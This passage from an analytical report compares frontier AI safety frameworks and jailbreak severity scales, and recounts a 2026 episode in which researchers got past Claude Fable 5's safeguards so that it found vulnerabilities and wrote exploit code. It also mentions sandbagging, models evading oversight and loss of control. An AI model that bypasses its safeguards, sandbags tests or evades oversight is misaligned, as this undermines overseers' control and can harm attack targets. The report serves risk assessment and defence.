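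None of the policy's four thresholds covers cyberattacks, so none applies specifically to the jailbreak class in the running example. A similar class that unlocked help with biological weapons would be directly relevant to the first threshold, and Anthropic lists several measures against such jailbreaks, including payments to outsiders who find them. Gradual disempowerment is missing because none of the thresholds would detect it. However, the permanent loss of human influence arguably fits Anthropic's definition of catastrophic risks as the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems".

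### Google's cross-cutting risk factor

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) covers the models of its laboratory Google DeepMind. Google starts with a wide range of possible risks and picks the domains where it thinks severe harm is most likely. It then traces the main paths to that harm and works out the minimum abilities a model would need to cause it. Google calls this minimum a Critical Capability Level.

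Google covers four domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and machine-learning research combined with misalignment. It calls research ability a "cross-cutting risk factor" because this ability could lead to severe harm through misuse, misalignment or structural risks. Structural risks are usually harms that arise from how AI changes institutions and incentives, without anyone misusing AI or any system acting against its instructions. Gradual disempowerment is one of these risks, so Google's reasoning includes it as something that faster AI research could worsen, but Google gives it no domain or threshold.

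Version 3.1 also introduced two Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that would be significant but not severe. One covers CBRN weapons. The other covers models that understand their situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out them significantly undermining human control. In the same version, Google merged misalignment, previously a separate exploratory domain, with machine-learning research. An assessor can't infer from the merger whether Google thinks the danger has grown or shrunk.

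The closest thing to a ranking in the framework is the security that Google recommends for each threshold, to stop thieves from copying a model:

| Threshold | Recommended security level |
|---|---|
| CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation | 2+ |
| Substantial acceleration of AI research | 3 |
| Full automation of AI research | 4 |

Google bases these levels on how well society could defend itself, how much a stolen model would help a thief, and how much tighter security would slow innovation, as well as the size of each risk. Two risks of very different sizes can therefore have the same level.

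Google treats a model that reaches none of the framework's thresholds as an acceptable risk, reasoning that it should lack the abilities needed for significant or severe harm. This makes sense for weapons, since a model that can't help anyone build one adds little to the danger. It works less well for gradual disempowerment, because models that are good at ordinary office work could displace people while staying below every threshold. Google has other responsibility practices for risks outside the framework.

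### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the most explicit rule for admission. Version 2, from April 2025, is the latest that OpenAI has published, though the company plans to revise it. OpenAI makes an ability a "tracked category" if the resulting risk meets five criteria:

1. **Plausible:** someone can identify a causal path from the ability to severe harm.
2. **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
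3. **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
4. **Net new:** people could not achieve the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to undo it.

Three categories meet all five criteria: biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a "High" threshold, where a model significantly increases an existing danger, and a "Critical" threshold, where it creates an unprecedented kind of danger.

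OpenAI also has five "research categories", which it studies but does not yet track. Some cover abilities that need better tests. Others cover abilities that would not cause harm directly but could weaken the safeguards against the tracked dangers. One example is sandbagging, where a model performs worse in a safety test than it would in real use.

Measurability clearly influenced which risks OpenAI currently tracks. Its Preparedness Framework used to have one category for model autonomy. Version 2 split this into three, tracking self-improvement and moving long-range autonomy and autonomous replication to the research list. OpenAI said it separated self-improvement because the danger and the tests are both distinct. It also said that its account of how the other two could cause harm was not yet mature enough for tracking. The split therefore lowered the status of two parts of the original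 category, even though the models had not become less autonomous.

OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to the research list. It explains that much of the relevant knowledge is classified, so it can't fully study the risk outside a classified setting, and that physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material, make these weapons hard to build. OpenAI treats both as reasons not to track the risk, although the secrecy only makes the risk harder for OpenAI to measure, while the physical barriers are a reason to think it is smaller.

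OpenAI ranks risks in two places. It prioritizes tests of biological abilities over tests of chemical ones, and research on nuclear risks over research on radiological ones, in both cases because the first could do more damage. These comparisons are relatively safe because the risks in each pair are closely related and described at the same level of detail.

### The legal definitions

A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets the requirements of California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the EU's Code of Practice, which helps developers of general-purpose models comply with the AI Act. The framework lists four "systemic risks": cyber offence, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

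The EU Code specifies four systemic risks. It also commits developers to a structured search for others, including risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Gradual disempowerment could qualify as a risk to society as a whole, so this search offers the clearest way to include it in any of the schemes. But a developer would have to decide to add it, and OpenAI currently lists only those four.

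California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk more narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

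OpenAI's governance framework uses a similar test of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. OpenAI gives this as one example of severe harm, so its definition could also include harm that builds up over many incidents.

These thresholds imply very different monetary values for a death. If 50 deaths are equivalent to $1 billion, each death is valued at $20 million, compared with $100,000 at the catastrophic level of Saeri and colleagues' survey. A financial loss of $2 billion or an accident that killed 200 people would count as "catastrophic" under California's definition but only as "severe" in the survey. An assessor who compares risks from several frameworks therefore can't treat words such as "severe" and "catastrophic" as a common scale.

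### The entries side by side

Sorting the entries by breadth, position and frame shows how much they differ:

| Entry | Where it appears | Breadth | Position | Frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-novel chemical or biological weapons | Anthropic | Narrow: known weapons, attackers with basic training | Capability | One developer's models |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Anthropic | Narrow: new weapons, well-funded teams | Capability | One developer's models |
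| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Anthropic | Broad: any sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier | Capability, reliance on AI, and event | AI companies now, perhaps governments later |
| Automated research | Anthropic | Very broad: could speed up many other threats | Capability that acts as a driver | The pace of AI progress as a whole |
| CBRN weapons | Google, OpenAI's governance framework, EU Code | Medium: four kinds of weapon | Capability and event | One model |
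| Cyberattacks | Google, both OpenAI frameworks, EU Code | Medium: many attackers and targets | Capability and event | One model |
| Harmful manipulation | Google, OpenAI's governance framework, EU Code | Broad: many kinds of influence and audience | Capability and event | One model, over many conversations |
| Stealth and situational awareness | Google | Medium | Capability that weakens oversight | One model, including use inside Google |
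| Machine-learning research | Google | Very broad | Capability that acts as a driver | Google's research teams and the pace of AI progress |
| Biological and chemical abilities | OpenAI, tracked | Medium | Capability | One model |
| AI self-improvement | OpenAI, tracked | Very broad | Capability that acts as a driver | OpenAI's research, over months |
| Long-range autonomy; autonomous replication | OpenAI, research | Broad | Capability | One model |
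| Sandbagging; undermining safeguards | OpenAI, research | Medium | Capability or tendency that creates a weakness | One model and its safeguards |
| Nuclear and radiological abilities | OpenAI, research | Narrow | Capability | One model |
| Loss of control | OpenAI's governance framework, EU Code | Broad | Event | One model |
| Catastrophic risk | SB 53 | Broad, within a few permitted kinds of model behaviour | Event and outcome | One incident |

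Most entries start from an ability and concern one model or one developer. This suits the people who use the frameworks, since a developer can test its model and decide whether to release it. Gradual disempowerment concerns the whole world over decades, and only the entries for automated research come close to that scope. The table is therefore a poor basis for ranking dangers by size. Each entry means that a company has found a believable path to severe harm, but a danger's absence from the table doesn't mean it is small.

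### Applying the tests to the running examples

OpenAI's five criteria give different results for the two running examples. For the jailbreak class, the relevant ability is the skill at breaking into computers that the jailbreak exposes:

| Criterion | Gradual disempowerment | Cyberattack ability exposed by the jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes, though people dispute the path | Yes |
| Measurable | No test of one model closely tracks it | Yes |
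| Severe | Yes if it ends in extinction, unclear if people live comfortably | Only in the worst cases |
| Net new | Yes, because 2021 tools could not replace people across society | Yes, if the model makes attacks much cheaper or larger |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Possibly irremediable | Yes, if critical systems fail at once |

The clearest obstacle to covering gradual disempowerment is that it is hard to measure. A developer can test whether a model finds flaws in software, but no test of a single model can show whether ministers and company boards will still be able to overrule their AI advisers in 2050, because that depends on many models and on how people use them.

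A slow harm can meet the fifth criterion if nobody can undo it. An assessor who agrees with Davidson that people would notice gradual disempowerment and respond would reject it at this step, while one who agrees with Kulveit and colleagues that it could be permanent would decide that it meets the criterion. The developer's tests can't settle whether people would be able to reverse it.

The jailbreak class would not become a category under OpenAI's rule, because it is a weakness. OpenAI deals with jailbreaks when it checks whether its safeguards are good enough. To show that they are, its staff can argue that a model refuses harmful requests even when users try jailbreaks, that monitors would catch an attacker in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. OpenAI can therefore delay a release because of jailbreaks without having to weigh them against gradual disempowerment for a place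 on the list.

The single-incident test excludes slow, distributed harm much more firmly. Suppose AI causes 1,000 separate business failures that each cost $100 million. The total loss is $100 billion, but no incident reaches the $1 billion threshold. A single $1.1 billion cyberattack passes, although it does about a ninetieth of the damage. Gradual disempowerment could affect everyone alive and still fail the test, unless it led to a particular event that was large enough by itself, such as an AI system seizing a weapons plant.

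The typical case of the jailbreak example is also too small to meet the threshold, though the worst credible case could. Even then, the result may depend on how officials count incidents. For example, one criminal group might use the same jailbreak against 40 hospitals, killing two patients at each. The 80 deaths would meet the threshold if officials counted the attacks as one incident, but each attack alone would fall far below it.

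California's definition creates another gap because its list of model behaviours is more specific than its description of the harm to victims. A model that runs the hospital attack without meaningful human oversight would fit the definition, but an attack that kills just as many people probably wouldn't if the model only advises a human attacker who directs every step.

### Persuasion as a test case

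The purpose of a list can decide which risks go on it, as OpenAI's treatment of persuasion shows. OpenAI tracked persuasion in its original Preparedness Framework and removed it in version 2. The company explained that persuasion did not fit its criteria, which now required a specific level of severe harm, and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would instead use its terms of service to restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and would monitor how people used the models after release.

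Persuasion then returned in the governance framework under harmful manipulation, one of the four systemic risks, which OpenAI says includes influence operations and election interference. It appears in one document and not the other because of the documents' purposes, not because of anything about persuasion itself. The Preparedness Framework serves OpenAI's own priorities, while the governance framework has to satisfy regulators. In its announcement of the governance framework, OpenAI describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

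Manipulation is on the list, but OpenAI treats it differently from the other three systemic risks. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for those three and describes three tiers of ability for each. It has no such tiers for manipulation and calls its approach exploratory. It argues that monitoring after release is often a better response than testing beforehand, because the harm depends on how people use the model in a campaign.

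Google has gone further and set a threshold for models that can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in important situations, to an extent that could reasonably cause severe harm. Google also calls this threshold exploratory, but the definition suggests that persuasion is at least partly measurable, since researchers can compare what people believe and do before and after they talk to a model. It is harder to establish that changed beliefs would lead to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

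Google cites the "lower velocity" of harm from manipulation, and society's ability to defend itself, as reasons against very costly measures to prevent theft of the model. Weighing speed when choosing safeguards is better than leaving slow risks out of a framework, because it can justify a cheaper safeguard today without implying that the eventual harm is small. Google still recommends the same security level for manipulation as for CBRN weapons and cyberattacks.

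Anthropic has no threshold for manipulation. It notes that its policy covers only catastrophic risks and that its rules for users and its research on AI's effects on society address other concerns. Saeri and colleagues' panel, by contrast, put false information among its five most severe risks. The panel did not have to find a measurable trigger for each risk, and its severity scale also counted likely harms that fell short of catastrophe. Those differences could explain the gap in priorities even if the experts and the companies agreed completely about what persuasive AI will do.

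### Whether frameworks should cover structural risks

The argument for gradual disempowerment leads to a criticism of these frameworks. If the main danger comes from many useful systems that each work as intended, a company could pass every test in its framework while contributing to the largest risk. Ziosi and colleagues' objection to capability thresholds supports this criticism, because the conditions that these thresholds leave out include how much people rely on AI and who can still overrule it.

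Reasoning about marginal risk makes this problem worse. When Google decides whether a release is acceptable, it may consider that similar models with weaker safeguards are already public, because its own model then adds less danger. OpenAI may also relax its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI announces the change, keeps its own protections stronger than that developer's, and judges that overall risk won't rise meaningfully. If thousands of systems cause a harm together, every developer could correctly say that its own share was small.

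Anthropic partly addresses this by promising to acknowledge significant absolute risks even where its own contribution is limited. Its board and an independent trust must approve a risk report if marginal reasoning is a major part of the decision to proceed. Anthropic also separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the industry, because the overall risk depends on several developers. These measures would be useful for a structural risk, but Anthropic currently applies them to its existing threats.

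Defenders of the frameworks reply that a developer needs a trigger it can measure and act on. Events at OpenAI in 2026 support this. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's response to a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. After deciding on 7 August that Astra might have reached the threshold, it required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. It estimates that monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20 per cent of the computing power being monitored.

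OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. Astra is the first model it has placed at the Critical level. The incident was also a reason for the slowdown, but the threshold gave staff a specific finding that called for specific and expensive precautions. It is hard to name a finding about gradual disempowerment that the same staff could use to decide which training run to stop.

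A measurable trigger can still have serious faults. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about version 2, expresses moderate worry about the thresholds, especially the one for cybersecurity. It notes that only the cybersecurity category triggers safeguards against misalignment, so protection against misalignment depends on where OpenAI sets the cybersecurity threshold. The post also observes that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical abilities. Version 2 only calls for halting further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards.

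After the events of August, OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". The changes it described to monitoring, alignment and secure research environments would widen the framework to cover more of a model's training but still leave out slow effects on society.

Defenders also point out that frameworks are only part of a company's safety work. OpenAI says it set a high bar for severe harm so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safeguards cover many lesser harms. This argument is fairly convincing for persuasion, because covert influence campaigns break OpenAI's rules, so its investigators can look for them and close the accounts behind them.

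The same reply is much weaker for gradual disempowerment, because the other policies cover misuse below the frameworks' thresholds better than they cover harm from permitted use. Gradual disempowerment could happen without anyone breaking a usage rule. Research on AI's effects on society could detect the trend, but the frameworks don't tie any particular result to a particular response.

Which risks can be measured also depends partly on what people are prepared to measure. Two of Anthropic's thresholds already consider more than one model's ability. Its threshold for misaligned AI takes into account how much people rely on AI systems and what those systems can access, and its threshold for automated research concerns the pace of AI progress as a whole. Someone could write a comparable threshold for the share of a government's decisions that officials no longer review. A government would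 be better placed than a single developer to collect the figures, because a developer would see only its own customers.

A developer can therefore defensibly leave gradual disempowerment out of its release tests, as long as someone else is responsible for that risk. The open search in the EU Code could lead a developer to document the risk, but a model developer controls only part of the process that causes it. An assessor who finds a danger missing from a framework should record which criterion excluded it. Exclusion for low severity is evidence about the danger's size, but a danger excluded because nobody can test for it before a release needs an estimate from another source and an institution that can act on it.

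## Scoring a narrow finding: jailbreak severity scales

A company's safety framework sets out when a model needs strong safeguards, but not how seriously to take each flaw that researchers later find in those safeguards. In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic disagreed about one such flaw. They had no agreed scale for judging it, and one of Anthropic's most powerful models went offline for almost three weeks.

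### The Claude Fable 5 episode

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government then learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities for them and written code showing how to exploit one.

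On 12 June the US Commerce Department responded with an export-control order. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes applying such controls to AI models and to access to them as unprecedented. Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign national, including those inside the United States and those it employed, could use either model. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

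On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the number at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

US officials and Anthropic described the danger very differently. Officials feared that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to Reuters' account of the Commerce Department's letter, relayed in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a narrow technique that had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known. The company later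 reported that many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that at least eight could also reproduce the code that showed how to exploit one.

These tests are good evidence that the help in Amazon's report was nothing special. They are weaker evidence about what else the same bypass might have unlocked, because the report covered only a few cases. Anthropic also had an obvious commercial reason to call the finding minor. In its favour, the company, two governments and several outside organisations had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours before the release without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful help. However, *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites Anthropic's own documentation that the UK AI Security Institute had built a jailbreak of Fable 5 within hours and extended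 it to longer autonomous tasks within days.

The government and Anthropic were probably rating different risks. Anthropic rated one technique and the help it made available. The letter, as Reuters described it, concerned misuse of the models by foreign intelligence services, a much broader risk that also covers jailbreaks nobody has found yet. An official could reasonably consider the technique minor and the broader risk serious. But then finding a minor jailbreak should hardly have changed the official's view of the broader risk, because Anthropic had said at launch that people would find such jailbreaks.

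The responses also differed in what they removed. The order removed the hazard, and with it a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic repaired the weakness by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. The classifier blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic made this repair even though it maintained that the bypass gave access only to routine defensive work. It takes a much larger danger to justify cutting off every user than to justify a repair like this one.

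### Anthropic's scale for cyber jailbreaks

Anthropic concluded that developers had no agreed way to decide which jailbreaks were urgent, and governments had no agreed way to decide when to act. In early July it published a draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it had worked on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

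An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What earns a low score | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker AI models, can already do the same | The help significantly speeds up even expert attackers |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | The technique works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | An attack works on the first or second try |
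| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | The technique is already public |

Capability gain concerns expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns expertise in handling AI models. A jailbreak could therefore be very useful to a professional hacker but take a rare talent for prompting to use.

The assessor adds the four scores, and the total gives a provisional level. But if the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, even if the technique is public and easy to use.

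Adding the scores makes sense if a point on any axis multiplies the danger by the same amount. If each point tripled the danger, two extra points would multiply it by nine. But Anthropic calls its scale only "logarithmic in spirit", and a point for discoverability may not multiply the danger as much as a point for capability gain. Because the scores are added, an extra point on one axis makes up for a missing point on another. A powerful jailbreak that only one trusted researcher knows about can therefore get the same level as a weaker one that anybody can copy from the internet, even though the developer may have weeks to fix the first and only hours to fix the second.

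Assessors can raise the provisional level but not lower it. They might raise it if the model has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, if no repair is likely soon, or if the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another one. This discretion is useful in an emergency, since a narrow technique can still produce a disastrous result. It also means that two jailbreaks may have the same level for different reasons, one because of the technique and the other because of a single output.

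In its plan for using the scale, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary measures immediately against the most severe jailbreaks. Its example is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. But none of the scale's four axes covers whether attackers are using a jailbreak, so an assessor has to learn that from another source.

### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic illustrates the scale with three hypothetical cases in which a jailbroken model does essentially the same thing. It finds Log4Shell, a real flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. In two cases, the model finds the flaw that month. The example assumes no other tool could find it then, so the jailbreak is severe. In the third case, the model finds it today, when every scanner detects it, so the capability gain is zero and the finding is CJS-0.

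The draft also gives examples at both ends of the scale. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports that the draft assigns CJS-4 to a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many kinds of attack, and CJS-0 to assistance with a database attack found in common tutorials.

By the same reasoning, the Fable 5 bypass would score little or nothing on capability gain, provided Anthropic's tests captured everything the bypass could do. The company's defence in June and the most influential axis of its scale both depend on comparison with existing tools. That is a reason for someone else to make the comparison, but it is still worth making, because blocking one source prevents very little harm if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere for free.

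A score that depends on existing tools can become outdated quickly. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading AI developers set up, warns that today's advanced ability may become common defensive practice. An assessor should therefore record the date with each jailbreak score, and should check what other tools became available between June and December before comparing levels from those months.

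The comparison can also understate the harm from a whole class of jailbreaks. Suppose attackers can get the same help by jailbreaking any of ten models. If one developer fixes its model, attackers can use the other nine, so each jailbreak's marginal contribution (how much total expected harm would fall if only that jailbreak disappeared) is close to zero. Fixing all ten could still prevent a great deal of harm, and an assessor who listed each model separately and added up the marginal contributions would miss almost all of it.

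Attackers do seem to have such choices. The nonprofit FAR.AI reports in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that the cost of reliably jailbreaking a leading model varied greatly among the four it tested. A developer deciding whether to repair its own model therefore needs a different figure from a government deciding whether to set a minimum standard for all models, even for the same technique.

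### Two other scales

Software security has used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) for almost two decades to score the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. The nonprofit Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams owns the system. Intigriti, a security company, says CVSS is meant to help response teams calculate severity quickly and easily. The latest version, 4.0, includes metrics for how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw and what impact that would have.

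Impact is harder to score for a jailbreak than for an ordinary software flaw. An ordinary flaw is usually in the product under attack, so an assessor can describe what would happen to that product. In the running example, the attacker uses the jailbroken model to attack something else, such as a hospital or company. The damage depends on that target, which the assessor has never examined. This may be why Anthropic scores what the attacker gains rather than the harm to the victim.

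0DIN, which pays researchers for jailbreaks, has a score that requires less judgement. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* rates a technique from 0 to 10:

JEF = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

BV is the share of tested AI companies whose models the technique affects, and BM is the share of tested models it affects. RT, or retargetability, is the share of forbidden subjects on which the technique works. FD, or fidelity, is the average quality of the forbidden answers, from 0 to 1.

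In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak affects three of five companies and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects, and produces answers that average 80 per cent for quality.

BV then contributes 1.5 points and BM 1.05, while RT contributes 2 and FD 2.4, which makes a score of 6.95.

The score depends on how the tester divides the subjects. Suppose the tester splits one of the two affected subjects, as 0DIN does with illegal drugs by testing methamphetamine and fentanyl separately. The jailbreak now works on three of four subjects and, if the average quality stays the same, scores 7.20. If the tester splits the unaffected subject instead, the jailbreak works on two of four and scores 6.45. The jailbreak is the same in both cases, so the difference of 0.75 points comes entirely from the list of subjects.

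The formula also counts every subject equally. 0DIN's standard tests include nerve agents, anthrax and the opening chapter of a Harry Potter novel. A technique that works on anthrax and nerve agents gets the same score as one that works on drugs and copyrighted text, provided the answers are equally good. Fidelity measures only how well the model answers a forbidden request, although 0DIN describes the score as partly a measure of how dangerous the output is.

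JEF has no term for what an attacker could do without the jailbreak. 0DIN accepts a technique only if it affects at least one model outside three families that 0DIN considers too prone to breaking their own rules. This is sensible for a bounty program, which shouldn't pay researchers for trivial findings, but those three families may be an attacker's most convenient substitutes for a jailbroken model.

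CNAS suggests four different axes for the US government. The proposals overlap but would often order the same jailbreaks differently:

| Scale | What it grades | Main ingredients | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS, 0 to 10 | Software flaws | Ease of exploiting the flaw, impact on the affected system | In the base score, whether attackers are exploiting the flaw and how much the system matters to its owner |
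| Anthropic's CJS, 0 to 4 | Jailbreaks that unlock cyberattack help | Capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponization, discoverability | How many models the jailbreak affects, and who would be attacked |
| 0DIN's JEF, 0 to 10 | Jailbreaks on any forbidden subject | Companies and models affected, range of subjects, quality of answers | Existing alternatives, and how dangerous each subject is |
| CNAS's proposed axes | Jailbreaks reported to the government | Universality, depth, danger of what the jailbreak unlocks, how far it has spread | A rule for combining the axes |

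"Depth" means whether a jailbreak works only for a single exchange, for a long conversation, or for a long task that the model carries out alone. Depth matters more as companies use AI as agents, and Anthropic's scale has no separate axis for it. Scores from different scales are not comparable, even though all of these scales grade security flaws. For example, a JEF score of 4 is below the middle of its range, while CJS-4 is the maximum.

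### Why narrow scores are worth having

Jailbreaks need to be sorted by severity because developers can't eliminate them. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in a security newsletter, Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a proof in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. A government therefore learns very little about a model from the mere existence of a jailbreak, and if any jailbreak justified a recall, every model would have to be recalled.

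Staff can score a narrow finding quickly. They reproduce the jailbreak, try the same tasks on other models and fill in four scores, without estimating how many criminals there are or what a blackout would cost. These scores are usually enough for a developer to choose which three of twenty reported flaws to repair this week. All twenty reports describe weaknesses in the same product over the same few days, so the problems of breadth, position and frame largely disappear.

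Shared terms would also have narrowed the argument in June. The letter to Anthropic gave no details of the security concern, and the company said it had received only verbal evidence. If both sides had scored the finding on the four axes, they could have seen whether they disagreed about the capability gain, the breadth or something else. A disagreement about capability gain is fairly easy to settle by running the same tasks on other models, as Anthropic did. The scores would not have settled whether to cut off access, because that also depends on how much the model's users would lose.

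Repeatability varies between the scales. Two people with the same test results will always calculate the same JEF score, and 0DIN automates much of the testing. Anthropic's scale requires more judgement, especially when an assessor raises a level, but it comes closer to measuring the real danger because it accounts for what attackers can already do. I expect repeatability to matter more for paying bounties, and capability gain to matter more for deciding whether to wake the engineers at night.

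### What software security learned from CVSS

Much of the criticism of CVSS concerns how organisations used it. Resilient Cyber explains that US federal agencies, and much of the private sector, set repair deadlines mainly by the base score, which measures a flaw's theoretical severity. That score does not reflect whether attackers are exploiting the flaw, whether they can reach the affected system, or what the system does for its owner. The article cites research that found choosing repairs by CVSS severity alone worked no better than choosing at random. Cox gave a similar warning about risk matrices.

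Security specialists have since added other tools, each of which covers part of the gap:

- The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Resilient Cyber reports that it can give the same risk coverage as a CVSS-based strategy for an eighth of the repair work, but it does not consider how important the affected system is.
- Catalogues of known exploited vulnerabilities list flaws that attackers have definitely used, so they miss attacks that nobody has confirmed.
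- Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization is a decision framework that takes account of an organisation's circumstances, though the data it needs are often incomplete.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has replaced its CVSS-based repair deadlines with this last approach. The change is a strong reason not to let a jailbreak's level dictate the response, but a weaker reason not to have levels, since Resilient Cyber still values CVSS as a common language and recommends combining it with the other evidence.

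Context matters at least as much for jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber compares a customer-service chatbot with a model that can act by itself on a company's live systems. The same technique could work on both and get the same score, but only the second model could shut anything down. Organisations were supposed to adjust CVSS scores for such differences in software, but most didn't, and Resilient Cyber expects most to skip that work for jailbreaks too.

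Predicting which jailbreaks attackers will use would require records of the ones they have used, and developers hold much of that information in their logs. Anthropic, for example, requires 30-day retention of Fable 5 customers' data, partly to study jailbreaks. Outsiders can score a technique, but they often can't see how many people have tried it.

Developers also tend to decide the severity of flaws in their own products. Gleave complains in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that they contest outsiders' ratings and set their own timetables for repairs. Resilient Cyber would prefer an independent body to maintain the scale and suggests OWASP, a software security organisation that is developing a broader score for AI vulnerabilities. Resilient Cyber's author helped found that scoring project and so has a stake in the recommendation, but an independent body would address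 a real conflict of interest.

In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*, Ferreira (2026) reported in November that the industry's Frontier Model Forum had proposed a CVSS-style rating system for jailbreaks. A common scale would spare researchers from translating between companies' ratings, but those ratings would not be independent if each company still scored its own models.

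### "Critical" and "catastrophic"

Even an independent, perfectly repeatable score would measure only how serious a weakness is compared with other weaknesses. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) makes a similar point about tests of hacking ability. Risk assessment typically involves identifying a hazard, then estimating how often it leads to a harmful event and what the consequences would be. A capability test identifies the hazard and provides part of the evidence on frequency. Jailbreak scores add some evidence about how easily attackers could get the model's help, but not about how many will try, whether their targets' defences will hold, or how much damage will follow.

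A higher severity rating is a reason to expect more harm when other factors are equal, but they rarely are. A CJS-4 jailbreak might cause no harm because the developer blocks it within an hour, while a CJS-2 jailbreak might cause a great deal if it stays open for a year and a competent group uses it against hospitals.

Similar severity labels can refer to different things, which is easy to forget. "Critical" describes a jailbreak on Anthropic's scale but a model's ability in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and "Catastrophic" in Saeri and colleagues' survey describes an outcome. A model could reach OpenAI's threshold and still have only minor jailbreaks. Converting any of these labels into another requires further estimates.

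A company's risk register might give both a CJS-4 jailbreak and gradual disempowerment five points out of five because one is labelled "critical" and the other "catastrophic", but the equal scores would be meaningless. If the company instead left gradual disempowerment unscored because no jailbreak scale applies to it, software that sorts the register might put it last. It is safer to keep the CJS level in the record's weakness field, where it can guide repairs, and leave the expected harm field empty until someone has estimated how attackers, substitutes and defences affect that harm.

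## What incident records can and cannot say about priorities

Jailbreak scores leave out how often attackers succeed and how much damage they do. The obvious place to look for those figures is records of past incidents, which are events in which an AI system caused, or nearly caused, harm. Incident counts depend on what the record-keeper treats as one incident and which harms get recorded, so they involve judgment even though they seem more objective than expert opinion.

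### What counts as one incident

The AI Incident Database, run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, separates incidents from reports. An incident is an event described by one or more reports, which are usually news articles. Contributors submit reports, and volunteer editors review them and group those about the same event. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, found 869 incidents and 4,406 reports in the database in January 2025, about five reports per incident.

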